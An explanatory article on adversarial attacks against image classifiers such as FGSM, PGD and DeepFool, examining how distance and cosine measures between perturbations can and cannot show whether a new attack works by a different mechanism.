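# Comparing Adversarial Perturbations by Distance, and What It Shows About Whether Attacks Share a Mechanism

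## What do FGSM, PGD and related attacks do to an image?

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier, usually a neural network, gives it the wrong label. The changed image typically looks the same to a person. Other attacks are usually compared with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes it in many small steps. Anyone who proposes a new attack faces the suspicion that it is one of these two under another name. One way to respond is to attack the same images with all three methods and measure the distances between the results. If the new method's images lie far from those of FGSM and PGD, the researcher concludes that the new attack works differently.

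Judging that argument takes some care about what the distance measures, and rather more about what "works differently" means.

### Images, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector of 3hw numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An attack moves that point from x, the clean (unattacked) image, to x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Both x and δ have d entries, one for each pixel value.

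The network turns the vector into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. It is close to 0 when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it.

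The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, shows the attacker which way to adjust each pixel value. It is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. The gradient gives the slope only at x, and the slope a short distance away may be different.

### One step and many steps

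Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. The attacker first fixes a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value, and then computes

$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. For an image of three pixels, with a budget of 1 and a gradient of (5, 1, −1) at the clean image, FGSM adds (+1, +1, −1). The first pixel affects the loss five times as strongly as either of the others, but FGSM changes all three by the same amount because the budget limits each pixel separately and the attack moves each one to its limit.

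If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. The same paper used this linear picture to explain why changes too small to notice can flip a label. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × d. Since d runs into the thousands, the score can change a lot even when ε is small. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its changes to the score cancel. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a perturbation with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

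PGD drops the assumption that the slope at x holds throughout the budget. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image (not at the clean one).
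3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: return any value that now differs from its clean value by more than ε to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and t for the number of steps so far,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

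An attacker can also repeat the whole procedure from a new random starting point, called a random restart, and keep the most damaging result. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they trained with 7 steps of 2 under a budget of 8.

In the three-pixel image, the two attacks can end at different points. With no random start and α = 0.25, PGD's first step moves in the same direction as FGSM, to (0.25, 0.25, −0.25). If the loss surface curves so that the gradient's second entry is negative from then on, PGD reverses the second pixel's direction while the other two continue as before. After six steps it reaches (+1, −1, −1), with the projection holding the first and third pixels at the edge of the budget. If the signs had never changed, PGD would have ended at the same point as FGSM.

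### Close relatives and different objectives

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM maximises the same loss as PGD, using the same repeated steps and clipping, but starts from the clean image instead of a random point.

The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the image x′ that minimises ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), with no fixed budget. The first term is the squared straight-line distance from the clean image x, and f shrinks as the logit of a chosen wrong class overtakes all the others. A binary search sets the coefficient c. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that c balances getting the wrong prediction against keeping the change small.

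DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for the smallest change in straight-line distance, but accepts any wrong label. It approximates the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

The Square attack makes random changes to the image without using gradients. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), it keeps the changes that bring the model's output scores closer to the attacker's goal.

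An attack's objective strongly affects how far its images end up from the clean one. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector, against 12% for FGSM with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. DeepFool's perturbations are smaller because it stops about as soon as it crosses a decision boundary, while FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount on every image, including images that needed far less. The gap is therefore not a sign of a new weakness in the network.

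### Three distances and a cosine

Researchers measure these differences with a few standard distances. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference, so a budget of ε limits the L∞ distance from the clean image. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance perfectly matches human perception.

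Each of them can serve two purposes. Distance from clean is the size of one perturbation. Pairwise distance separates two attacked versions of the same clean image. For the two perturbations of the three-pixel example, the one from FGSM and the one from PGD, they come out like this:

| Measure | (+1, +1, −1) from clean | (+1, −1, −1) from clean | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| L2 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2 |
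| L∞ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two perturbations differ on one pixel in three. The attacked images are closer to each other than to the clean image in L1 distance, but farther apart in L2. The L∞ distance between them is already at its maximum, twice the budget, because a single pixel with opposite full-size changes is enough to reach it. The same attacks can therefore be presented as similar by reporting L1 or as different by reporting L∞.

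Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction and ignores size. For perturbations a and b it is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2 \, \|b\|_2},$$

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the example the products are 1, −1 and 1, which sum to 1, and each length is √3, so the cosine is 1/3. With only three pixels that is hard to interpret, but in a space of thousands of dimensions unrelated perturbations tend to have a cosine near 0.

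Distance and cosine can rank the same pairs of perturbations in opposite orders. Doubling the first perturbation, (+1, +1, −1), gives (+2, +2, −2). The L1 distance between these two is 3, more than the 2 between FGSM and PGD, but they point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. A naive novelty test based on distance would therefore classify FGSM with a bigger budget as a new attack.

The cosine is also an unreliable test of whether two attacks follow the same procedure. For the earlier gradient of (5, 1, −1), FGSM moves the image along the signs, (+1, +1, −1). An attack that minimises L2 size on a linear two-class model, as DeepFool does, moves it along the gradient. The cosine between these two directions is 7/9, or about 0.78, even though both attacks use the same information about the network and differ only in how they measure the size of a change.

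Cosine similarity can also compare the steps of a single attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) computes the cosine between the gradients at successive PGD steps and interprets values near 1 as a stable direction, values near 0 as rapid fluctuation and negative values as oscillation. When the value stays near 1, PGD is likely to move in roughly the same direction as FGSM's single step.

### Four meanings of "the same mechanism"

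People use "mechanism" in four senses when they compare attacks. Two attacks may follow the same procedure, optimising the same quantity under the same limits with the same kind of step. They may push the pixels in the same direction, even by different procedures. They may disturb the same features inside the network. A feature is a pattern, such as an edge or a texture, that some part of the network responds to. Or they may fool the same other models and be stopped by the same defences. Pixel distances and cosines are direct evidence only about direction. FGSM and PGD, which are very closely related, show that similarity in one sense guarantees little similarity in another.

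FGSM and PGD are very similar procedures. Mądry and colleagues describe both as attempts to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most, which makes PGD a more intensive version of FGSM. They could also be classed as different procedures if PGD's random start and repeated gradient steps are considered essential, and the mathematics doesn't settle which classification is right. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that even for the same problem, different solvers, losses and distance metrics produce perturbations with different patterns.

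Whether FGSM and PGD perturb an image in similar directions depends on the network. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then produces adversarial examples close to PGD's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, describe a case where the two attacks stopped agreeing. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 8/255, a common way to make a network resistant to attack. This worked for about 20 passes through the data. Then, within a single pass, the network's accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped sharply, and the cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell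 from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the clean image no longer indicated how the loss changed nearby, a case of gradient masking.

Neither attack's code had changed, so the distance between FGSM and PGD images depends on the network as well as the attacks. A researcher who measured it before the collapse and another who measured it after would have reached opposite conclusions about whether PGD "works differently". A further experiment in the same paper shows that the difference that mattered in training was which pixels each attack raised and which it lowered. FGSM always moves each pixel up or down by the full budget, whereas PGD can stop partway. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD's training perturbations to full-size changes as well, the resulting network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, while training with FGSM ended at zero.

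There is less evidence about what the attacks do inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the last of the four groups of layers in the image classifier ResNet18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many, even though the two attacks use nearly the same method. These counts do not show which features each attack activates, so FGSM might still rely on some of the same features as PGD. PGD's higher success rate may also explain some of the difference.

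FGSM and PGD differ more clearly in behaviour. A network can resist FGSM but have no resistance to PGD, as the collapse in training showed. The attacks also differ in transfer, which is the success of a perturbation against a network other than the one it was computed on (its source model). *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) summarises earlier findings that iterative attacks work better than one-step attacks on the source model but worse on other networks.

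Kurakin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they printed images that a network confidently misclassified, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the photographs through the network again. At a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, 5.1% of the FGSM images and 60.0% of the BIM images went back to their correct label. The gap narrowed at smaller budgets but never closed, and at a budget of 2 the shares were 49.5% and 80.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to the iterative attack finding subtler perturbations, adapted to exact pixel values, which the camera then destroys.

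## How does the distance test work, and what would unrelated perturbations score?

The distance test measures the average L1 distance between each pair of versions of an image: clean, FGSM, PGD and new attack. The numbers in the table below are invented, but their size is realistic for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072 pixel values) when all three attacks use a budget of 8/255.

| L1 distance | Clean | FGSM | PGD | New attack |
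|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| FGSM | | 0 | 38.6 | 83.8 |
| PGD | | | 0 | 86.7 |

The first row gives the distances from the clean image, and the other two rows give the pairwise distances. FGSM and PGD are closely related, the argument goes, and they are 38.6 apart. The new attack is more than twice as far from each of them, almost as far as the clean image is. By this reasoning, it must push the pixels in a different direction and perhaps exploits a different weakness in the network.

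To judge whether 83.8 is a large distance, we need two reference values that the table lacks. One is the distance between two runs of the same attack, since a random restart alone can change PGD's result. The other is the distance between two unrelated perturbations, which we can calculate with simple arithmetic but which depends on their size and shape.

### Comparisons in print

There is particular reason to suspect that attacks built from interpretability methods repeat FGSM. These methods estimate how much each pixel value contributed to a network's output. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) lists only two differences between FGSM and the simplest of them. FGSM takes the gradient of a loss calculated from the output, rather than of the output itself, and then keeps only the signs. An attack that starts from such an interpretation may well change the pixels the way FGSM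 does.

A recent attack of this family uses SHAP values. The SHAP value of a pixel value is its average contribution to the output over all the combinations of other pixel values that could accompany it (software estimates this from a sample, because there are too many combinations to evaluate). Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, found that very dark and very bright pixel values tend to have large SHAP values, while mid-range values have little influence. Their attack therefore changes a pixel value only if it is close to black or white and its SHAP value is large. The suggested threshold is two standard deviations. The size of the change is proportional to the SHAP value.

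This attack caused more misclassifications than an FGSM-type attack on three of four datasets: 73% against 52% on animal faces, 98% against 69% on human faces and 60% against 34% on MNIST. On photographs of cats and dogs it caused fewer, 89% against 98%. Mollard and colleagues attribute the stronger results to the difference in method, since FGSM changes every pixel by a constant amount while their attack concentrates on the important areas. Their evidence is example images and these misclassification rates, neither of which measures direction. They also matched the strengths of the two attacks by eye, so some of the gap may come from perturbation size. The attack's direction may well differ from FGSM's, because its published formula lowers bright pixel values and raises dark ones whatever the sign of the SHAP value, a rule with no obvious connection to the sign of a gradient. Computing the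 cosine between the two attacks' perturbations would settle the question with little work.

Other comparisons report distances, but mostly the ones in the first row of the table. *IWA* (2021) builds an attack from integrated gradients, an interpretability method that averages gradients along a path of images. It limits the change using L0, the number of pixel values changed, together with L1 or L2 distance, all measured from the clean image.

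*TabAttackBench* (2025), which covers tabular data instead of images, reports an average L2 distance from the clean input of 1.33 for PGD and 0.89 for FGSM on one wine-quality dataset with a logistic regression model. It also interprets a difference in outlier rates, the share of attacked records that look anomalous, as evidence of "fundamentally different approaches to perturbation optimisation" between attacks with L∞ and L2 limits. Those attacks do follow different procedures by design, but outlier rates and distances from clean inputs describe each perturbation on its own. Two attacks that differ on either measure could produce perturbations at any angle to each other.

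The closest published match to the full table is a heat map in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023), which compares attacks on face images pair by pair. It uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance calculated from a neural network's internal activity, instead of L1. The paper also sorted the perturbations from seven gradient attacks into seven clusters, on the reasoning that attacks without any similarity would each fill their own cluster. The clusters were mixed, and the paper concluded that the attacks are similar. This test also lacks a baseline. Seven batches of unrelated random noise would produce mixed clusters too, because samples from the same batch would be no more alike than samples from different batches.

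### When every pixel value moves by the full budget

The unrelated score is easiest to derive when both perturbations change every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Let q be the fraction of pixel values on which their signs differ. Where the signs agree, the two attacked images coincide. Where they differ, the images are 2ε apart. Therefore

$$\text{pairwise L1} = 2\varepsilon q d, \qquad \text{L1 from clean} = \varepsilon d, \qquad \cos = (1-q) - q = 1 - 2q.$$

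Dividing the first by the second gives 2q, which is the same as 1 − cos.

If a coin flip decides each sign, q is close to one half, so the cosine is about 0 and the pairwise distance is about εd. Two unrelated attacks therefore produce images about as far from each other as each is from the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, that distance is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4. The largest possible distance is twice that, about 192.8, and it occurs only if the second attack reverses every sign of the first.

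In the invented table, FGSM and PGD are 38.6 apart, which means they disagree on 20% of the signs and have a cosine of 0.6. The new attack disagrees with FGSM on 43.5% of the signs, for a cosine of 0.13, and with PGD on 45%, for a cosine of 0.10. Its distances from both are a little below the distance expected between unrelated perturbations. The researcher who called it "almost as far away as the clean image" described the distance correctly, but that distance is evidence of some agreement with FGSM.

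Unrelated perturbations score differently under the other two distances. In L2, each attacked image is ε√d from the clean image, here 1.74, and two attacked images whose perturbations have independent signs are √2 times as far from each other, 2.46. In L∞, practically every pair of perturbations with thousands of entries scores the maximum, 2ε.

Real attacks usually come close to the full-budget assumption. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, divided the L2 size of each successful CIFAR-10 perturbation by its L∞ size. This ratio is at most √3,072, about 55.4, which it reaches only when every pixel value changes by the same amount. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.03, the ratio ranged from 41.9 to 55.4 for FGSM and from 43.6 to 55.4 for PGD. A perturbation that changed 57% of the pixel values by the full budget and left the rest alone would also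 have a ratio of 41.9. FGSM applies the full budget to every pixel value, so the shortfall probably comes from clipping values already near black or white to the valid range.

When Garaev and colleagues limited PGD by L2 size instead, the ratio fell to between 4.6 and 14.4, which means that the perturbations changed some pixel values much more than others. The arithmetic for sign patterns does not apply to these perturbations.

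### Same size, different shape

For perturbations that are not sign patterns, the unrelated score follows from a small observation. Suppose one attack changes a pixel value by 3 and the other changes it by 1. If the signs agree, the results differ by 2, and if the signs disagree, they differ by 4. With a coin flip the average is 3, the larger of the two changes. The same holds for any two magnitudes, so for perturbations a and b with unrelated signs,

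$$\text{expected pairwise L1} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \max(|a_i|, |b_i|).$$

When the two perturbations have the same L1 size, this sum is between one and two times that size, depending on how evenly each perturbation spreads its change over the image. The table gives the score for several shapes, assuming both perturbations have the same shape and size. It also gives a measure of evenness, which is the L1 size divided by the product of √d and the L2 size.

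| Shape of both perturbations | Unrelated pairwise L1 ÷ L1 from clean | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| ±ε on every pixel value | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 4/3 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | √2, about 1.41 | 0.80 |
| ±ε on a random tenth of the pixel values | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| ±ε on separate halves of the image | 2 | 0.71 |

The cosine is 0, or close to it, in every row. Two unrelated attacks that each change a few scattered pixel values will therefore look almost twice as different in L1 as two unrelated attacks that change every value, even though neither pair is more closely aligned. The same distance can also correspond to different cosines. When the pairwise distance equals the distance from the clean image, sign patterns are unrelated, but perturbations with Gaussian entries have a cosine of 0.5.

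Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, prove that the L1 size of a change is at least its L2 size and at most √d times its L2 size. The two sizes are equal when only one pixel value changes, and the L1 size is √d times the L2 size when every pixel value changes by the same amount. Evenness therefore ranges from 1/√d to 1, and anyone can compute it from a paper that reports both sizes.

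Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli report both for sample CIFAR-10 images in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. Their FGSM example comes to 1.00 and one of their PGD examples to 0.93. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the labels a network returns, comes to 0.71. JSMA, which changes the most influential pixel values, comes to 0.13, the same as a perturbation that changes about 1.6% of pixel values by equal amounts. The L0 entry for that JSMA image is 3,072, which is every pixel value, so counting changed values would not have shown this concentration. Presumably L0 counts tiny changes everywhere, perhaps from rounding, as much as the large ones.

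The same attack can also produce perturbations of different shapes, depending on its settings. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), raising PGD's step size made the attack stronger but increased the share of pixels it changed by more than 0.01. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), attacks with an L1 limit spread their changes over many more pixel values when the largest single change was also capped. This happened even when the perturbations were matched on L1 size, so matching two attacks this way does not make their scores comparable.

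Shape also affects the cosine. The cosine between a full-budget sign pattern and any other perturbation can't exceed the other perturbation's evenness. A perturbation as concentrated as that JSMA example could agree with FGSM on the sign of every change it makes and still have a cosine of only 0.13. Two full-budget perturbations have that same cosine when 56.5% of their signs agree. Reporting the share of matching signs next to the cosine distinguishes the two cases.

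### Different sizes

Doubling FGSM's budget leaves the cosine at 1, as in the three-pixel example, unless clipping to the valid pixel range changes the perturbation. But on CIFAR-10, the L1 distance between FGSM at 4/255 and FGSM at 8/255 is 3,072 × 4/255, or 48.2. Two perturbations that change every value by 8/255, but have opposite signs on a quarter of the values, are also 48.2 apart, and their cosine is 0.5. L1 distance alone therefore can't distinguish a difference in strength from a difference in direction.

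When one perturbation is much larger than the other, direction hardly affects the L1 distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the distance is at least the difference of their sizes and at most the sum. In the sample images from Puccetti and colleagues, the HopSkipJump perturbation has an L1 size of 8.3 and a PGD perturbation has an L1 size of 116.5. Two perturbations of those sizes on the same image would be between 108.2 and 124.8 apart, whatever their directions. A measured distance of 110 would be near the bottom of that range and would suggest that the two largely agree, but a researcher might report it as evidence that HopSkipJump had found something far from PGD.

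The same problem affects interpretability-based attacks that leave most of the image unchanged. Suppose FGSM changes every pixel value by 0.2, and a new attack changes only 5% of them, also by 0.2. The two attacked images then differ by 0.2 on each of the other 95%, so the distance between them is 0.95 to 1.05 times FGSM's distance from the clean image, depending on how the new attack changes its 5%. Even if it matched FGSM exactly on those values, the distance in the table would still be 0.95 times FGSM's distance from the clean image.

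One remedy is to keep L1 but also report the range of distances possible given the two perturbations' magnitudes. The smallest possible distance is the sum of | |aᵢ| − |bᵢ| |, which occurs if all signs agree. The largest is the sum of |aᵢ| + |bᵢ|, which occurs if none do. The score for unrelated perturbations, the sum of the larger of |aᵢ| and |bᵢ|, is exactly halfway between them. For FGSM at 4/255 and 8/255, the range is 48.2 to 144.6, and the measured distance is 48.2, so all the signs agree. For two full-budget perturbations, the range is 0 to 192.8, so a distance of 48.2 is a quarter of the way up.

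L2 distance is more convenient here, because it has an exact link to the cosine:

$$\|a-b\|_2^2 = \|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2 - 2\,\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2\cos(a,b).$$

If a paper reports the L2 sizes of two perturbations of an image and the L2 distance between them, a reader can calculate their cosine, whatever their shape. If it reports only averages over many images, the result is approximate unless the sizes barely vary. No such formula exists for L1.

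A fair comparison reruns each attack under a common size budget instead of clipping the larger perturbation afterwards, because a clipped perturbation may no longer be an adversarial example. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, finished L1 attacks on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images mostly stopped working after clipping to a cap of 16/255 per pixel value. APGD-L1 succeeded on 46.7% of images after clipping, compared with 92.2% when it searched under the cap from the start. For FMN-L1, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%.

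### How much agreement could be chance?

Two unrelated perturbations rarely have a cosine of exactly 0. For random sign patterns, the cosine is the average of d coin flips worth +1 or −1, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.018 on CIFAR-10. About 95% of unrelated full-budget pairs would have an L1 distance within 3.4 of the expected 96.4.

The new attack in the invented table had a cosine of 0.13 with FGSM, about seven standard deviations above 0. By this calculation, chance would practically never produce a cosine that high. Yet the attack's L1 distance from FGSM is 83.8, only 13% below the unrelated score of 96.4, and only a careful reader would notice the difference.

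The baseline for unrelated perturbations depends on image size. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, which gives a standard deviation of 0.036, while a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, which gives 0.0026. At a budget of 8/255, the unrelated L1 distance is 24.6 for the MNIST digit and 4,722 for the colour image, so raw L1 distances from different datasets are not comparable.

A cosine can be far above chance and still be small. At 0.13, the two attacks agree on 56.5% of signs, compared with 50% by chance. The part of the new perturbation that points along FGSM's amounts to an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.13 × 8/255, or roughly 1/255. That would do little to a well-defended network, but some undefended networks misclassify inputs after changes not much bigger, so the shared part could account for some of the new attack's success.

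A low cosine between two single perturbations doesn't rule out a shared pattern, because noise lowers the cosine. If each perturbation consisted of one common pattern plus independent noise, and the pattern made up 13% of the squared length, the cosine would also be 0.13. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averages out the noise before comparing attacks and reports cosines of 0.43 to 0.64 between algorithms.

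### Correlated pixels and an empirical baseline

The 0.018 figure assumes 3,072 independent signs, but real perturbations have fewer. Neighbouring pixels often change together, as do the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. If all twelve values in each 2 by 2 block of pixels share a sign, the image has only 256 independent signs, and the standard deviation rises to 1/16, or 0.063. A cosine of 0.13 is then about two standard deviations from 0, which is only suggestive. With 4 by 4 blocks, there are 64 independent signs and the standard deviation is 0.125, so 0.13 is about one standard deviation from 0, which could easily happen by chance.

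Since nobody knows the true number of independent signs in advance, it is safer to measure the chance level:

1. For each image, compute the cosine between FGSM's perturbation and the new attack's perturbation.
2. Pair FGSM's perturbation of that image with the new attack's perturbation of a different image, and compute the cosine again. Repeat with many different partners.
3. Compare the two sets of cosines. If the matched pairs score well above nearly all the mismatched ones, the attacks agree about something specific to each image.

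The mismatched pairs keep the blotches and colour patterns that each attack typically produces, so the spread of their distances includes the effect of correlated pixels. Pairing perturbations of images from the same class makes the check stricter, because an attack may change all cat images in a similar way.

But this baseline can be too high. A perturbation that works on many images is called universal. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that universal perturbations computed from different starting points resembled one another, even with an added penalty meant to make their effects inside the network diverge. If FGSM and the new attack both add a little of such a common pattern to every image, the average cosine of mismatched pairs will be above 0. Treating that average as the score of unrelated perturbations would then hide a real similarity between the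 attacks.

A second baseline is to shift one of the two perturbations sideways by several pixels, wrapping the overflow round to the other edge. This keeps most of its texture but breaks its alignment with the other perturbation. If mismatched pairs score higher than shifted ones, the attacks probably share a pattern that does not depend on the image. The shift has to be longer than the width of a typical blotch, or the blotches will still overlap their original positions.

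Black and white areas need separate treatment because a pixel value of 0 can only rise and a value of 1 can only fall, so any two attacks will agree there to some extent. If two random sign patterns are applied to an all-black background and the downward changes are discarded, as an attack must do to keep the image valid, each perturbation raises a random half of the pixel values and leaves the rest unchanged. The cosine between them is about 0.5, even though neither depends on a network. The L1 distance between them still equals each one's L1 distance from the clean image, so the rule that the ratio is 1 − cos also fails. This matters most for MNIST, where the background is black. Computing the cosine only over pixel values at least ε away from both ends of the range removes the problem.

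### What to report

The test starts with the size of each perturbation in L1, L2 and L∞. Together, these norms show whether the attacks used comparable budgets and how evenly they spread the change over the image. All attacks should run on the same images and under the same limit. If an attack can't, the table should give the range of possible distances beside its entries.

The direction of perturbations should be measured separately from the distance between them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), for example, defines a measure of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of an image, averaged over the data. It uses this measure to evaluate a network, whereas a paper about a new attack would use it to evaluate the attack. Because the value depends on both, a report of cosines should name the network, describe how it was trained, and give the attack settings. In the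 2022 paper, PGD ran for 10 iterations with a step size of a quarter of the budget.

The average alone is not enough, because a mean cosine of 0.3 could come from moderate agreement on every image or from near-identical perturbations on a third of the images and unrelated ones on the rest. The spread across images distinguishes these cases, and so does a separate average for images on which both attacks succeeded. The results should also include the share of matching signs and the scores of mismatched and shifted pairs.

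The remaining entry is the repeat score, found by running each attack twice from different starting points and measuring the cosine and distance between the two results. If two runs of PGD have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, a new attack whose cosine with PGD is 0.25 is hardly distinguishable from another run of PGD.

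## Do repeated runs and close relatives of an attack give similar perturbations?

Two runs of PGD on the same image and network can differ only in their random starting points. If distance could detect a difference in procedure, the two results should lie close together. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget around each image and continuing every run until the loss stopped rising.

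For each image, the runs ended at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This held both on ordinary networks and on adversarially trained ones (networks that learned from attacked images), where the losses were much lower. But the endpoints were spread widely. The L2 distances between them were close to the distance expected between two random points in the budget, and the angles were close to 90°.

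An angle of 90° means a cosine of 0, the score of unrelated perturbations. These runs used the same code, loss, budget and network, but a researcher who applied the distance test to two of them without knowing their origin would conclude that they came from different attacks. A large distance is therefore no evidence that two attacks follow different procedures.

The reported distances are a little hard to reconcile with the angles. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, two random points within the budget are about 1.42 apart in L2, while two full-budget sign patterns at a right angle are 2.46 apart. PGD usually ends near the full budget, so the distances and angles are consistent only if many pixel changes stayed well below the limit, or if "close to" was meant loosely. The angles are the better guide because they don't depend on the size of the perturbations.

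### Between the endpoints

The right angles between runs must come mostly from the network, because different starting points lead to different gradients. Short runs do keep some noise from their starting points. With 40 steps of 0.01, PGD can change an MNIST pixel by at most 0.4, so a perturbation that starts at −0.3, one end of the allowed range, can't reach +0.3, the other end. But if the gradient's signs never changed, two such runs would still have a cosine of about 0.95 (ignoring the limits of the valid pixel range).

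Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of the adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to apply thresholds that block pixel changes too small to cross them. Where this makes the gradient exactly zero, PGD's step is also zero, so the starting noise stays in the final perturbation. Some of the distance between two runs on that network may therefore be noise that has no effect on the output.

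Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of endpoints. The loss was highest at the two ends and dropped by a constant factor in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point along the whole line. The midpoint of two full-budget perturbations keeps the changes they share and cancels the rest, so for an unrelated pair it leaves about half the pixel values unchanged. The midpoint still raises the loss, which suggests that the two perturbations have compatible effects on the network even though they are at right angles, but doesn't prove that they use the same features.

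Some of the successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the clean image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear. The overall correlation with the gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew.

A perturbation can have a negative inner product with the gradient but a positive cosine with FGSM's perturbation, because FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs. Take the earlier gradient of (5, 1, −1) and a perturbation of (−1, +1, −1). Their inner product is −5 + 1 + 1 = −3, but the perturbation agrees with FGSM's (+1, +1, −1) on two of three pixels and has a cosine of 1/3 with it. Anyone who reports agreement with "the gradient direction" should say whether they used the gradient itself or its signs.

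### Do restarts reach the same wrong class?

Restarts that follow the same procedure might still exploit different weaknesses. One run could push a picture of a cat towards "dog" and another towards "frog", using different features. The final loss would not distinguish them, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on its starting point. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, a single 40-step run of PGD left 93.2% accuracy, and the best of 20 runs left 90.4%. The starting point therefore decided whether the attack worked on nearly 3% of the digits.

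Different pixel changes can still produce similar outputs. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, compared starting points by the distances between the logits they produce. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, uniformly random starts had a mean pairwise output distance of 0.38, although their pixel changes were unrelated. A few steps of PGD raised this only to 0.43. Their method takes two gradient steps that increase a randomly weighted sum of the logits, then starts PGD from there. These starting points had a mean pairwise output distance of 6.41.

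With 20 restarts and equal computation, the more varied starts reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.45%, compared with 46.06% for random starts. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were 42.3% and 43.5%. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Random restarts evidently miss some ways of fooling these networks, though on few images. The output distances are for starting points, not finished attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary runs end in different classes.

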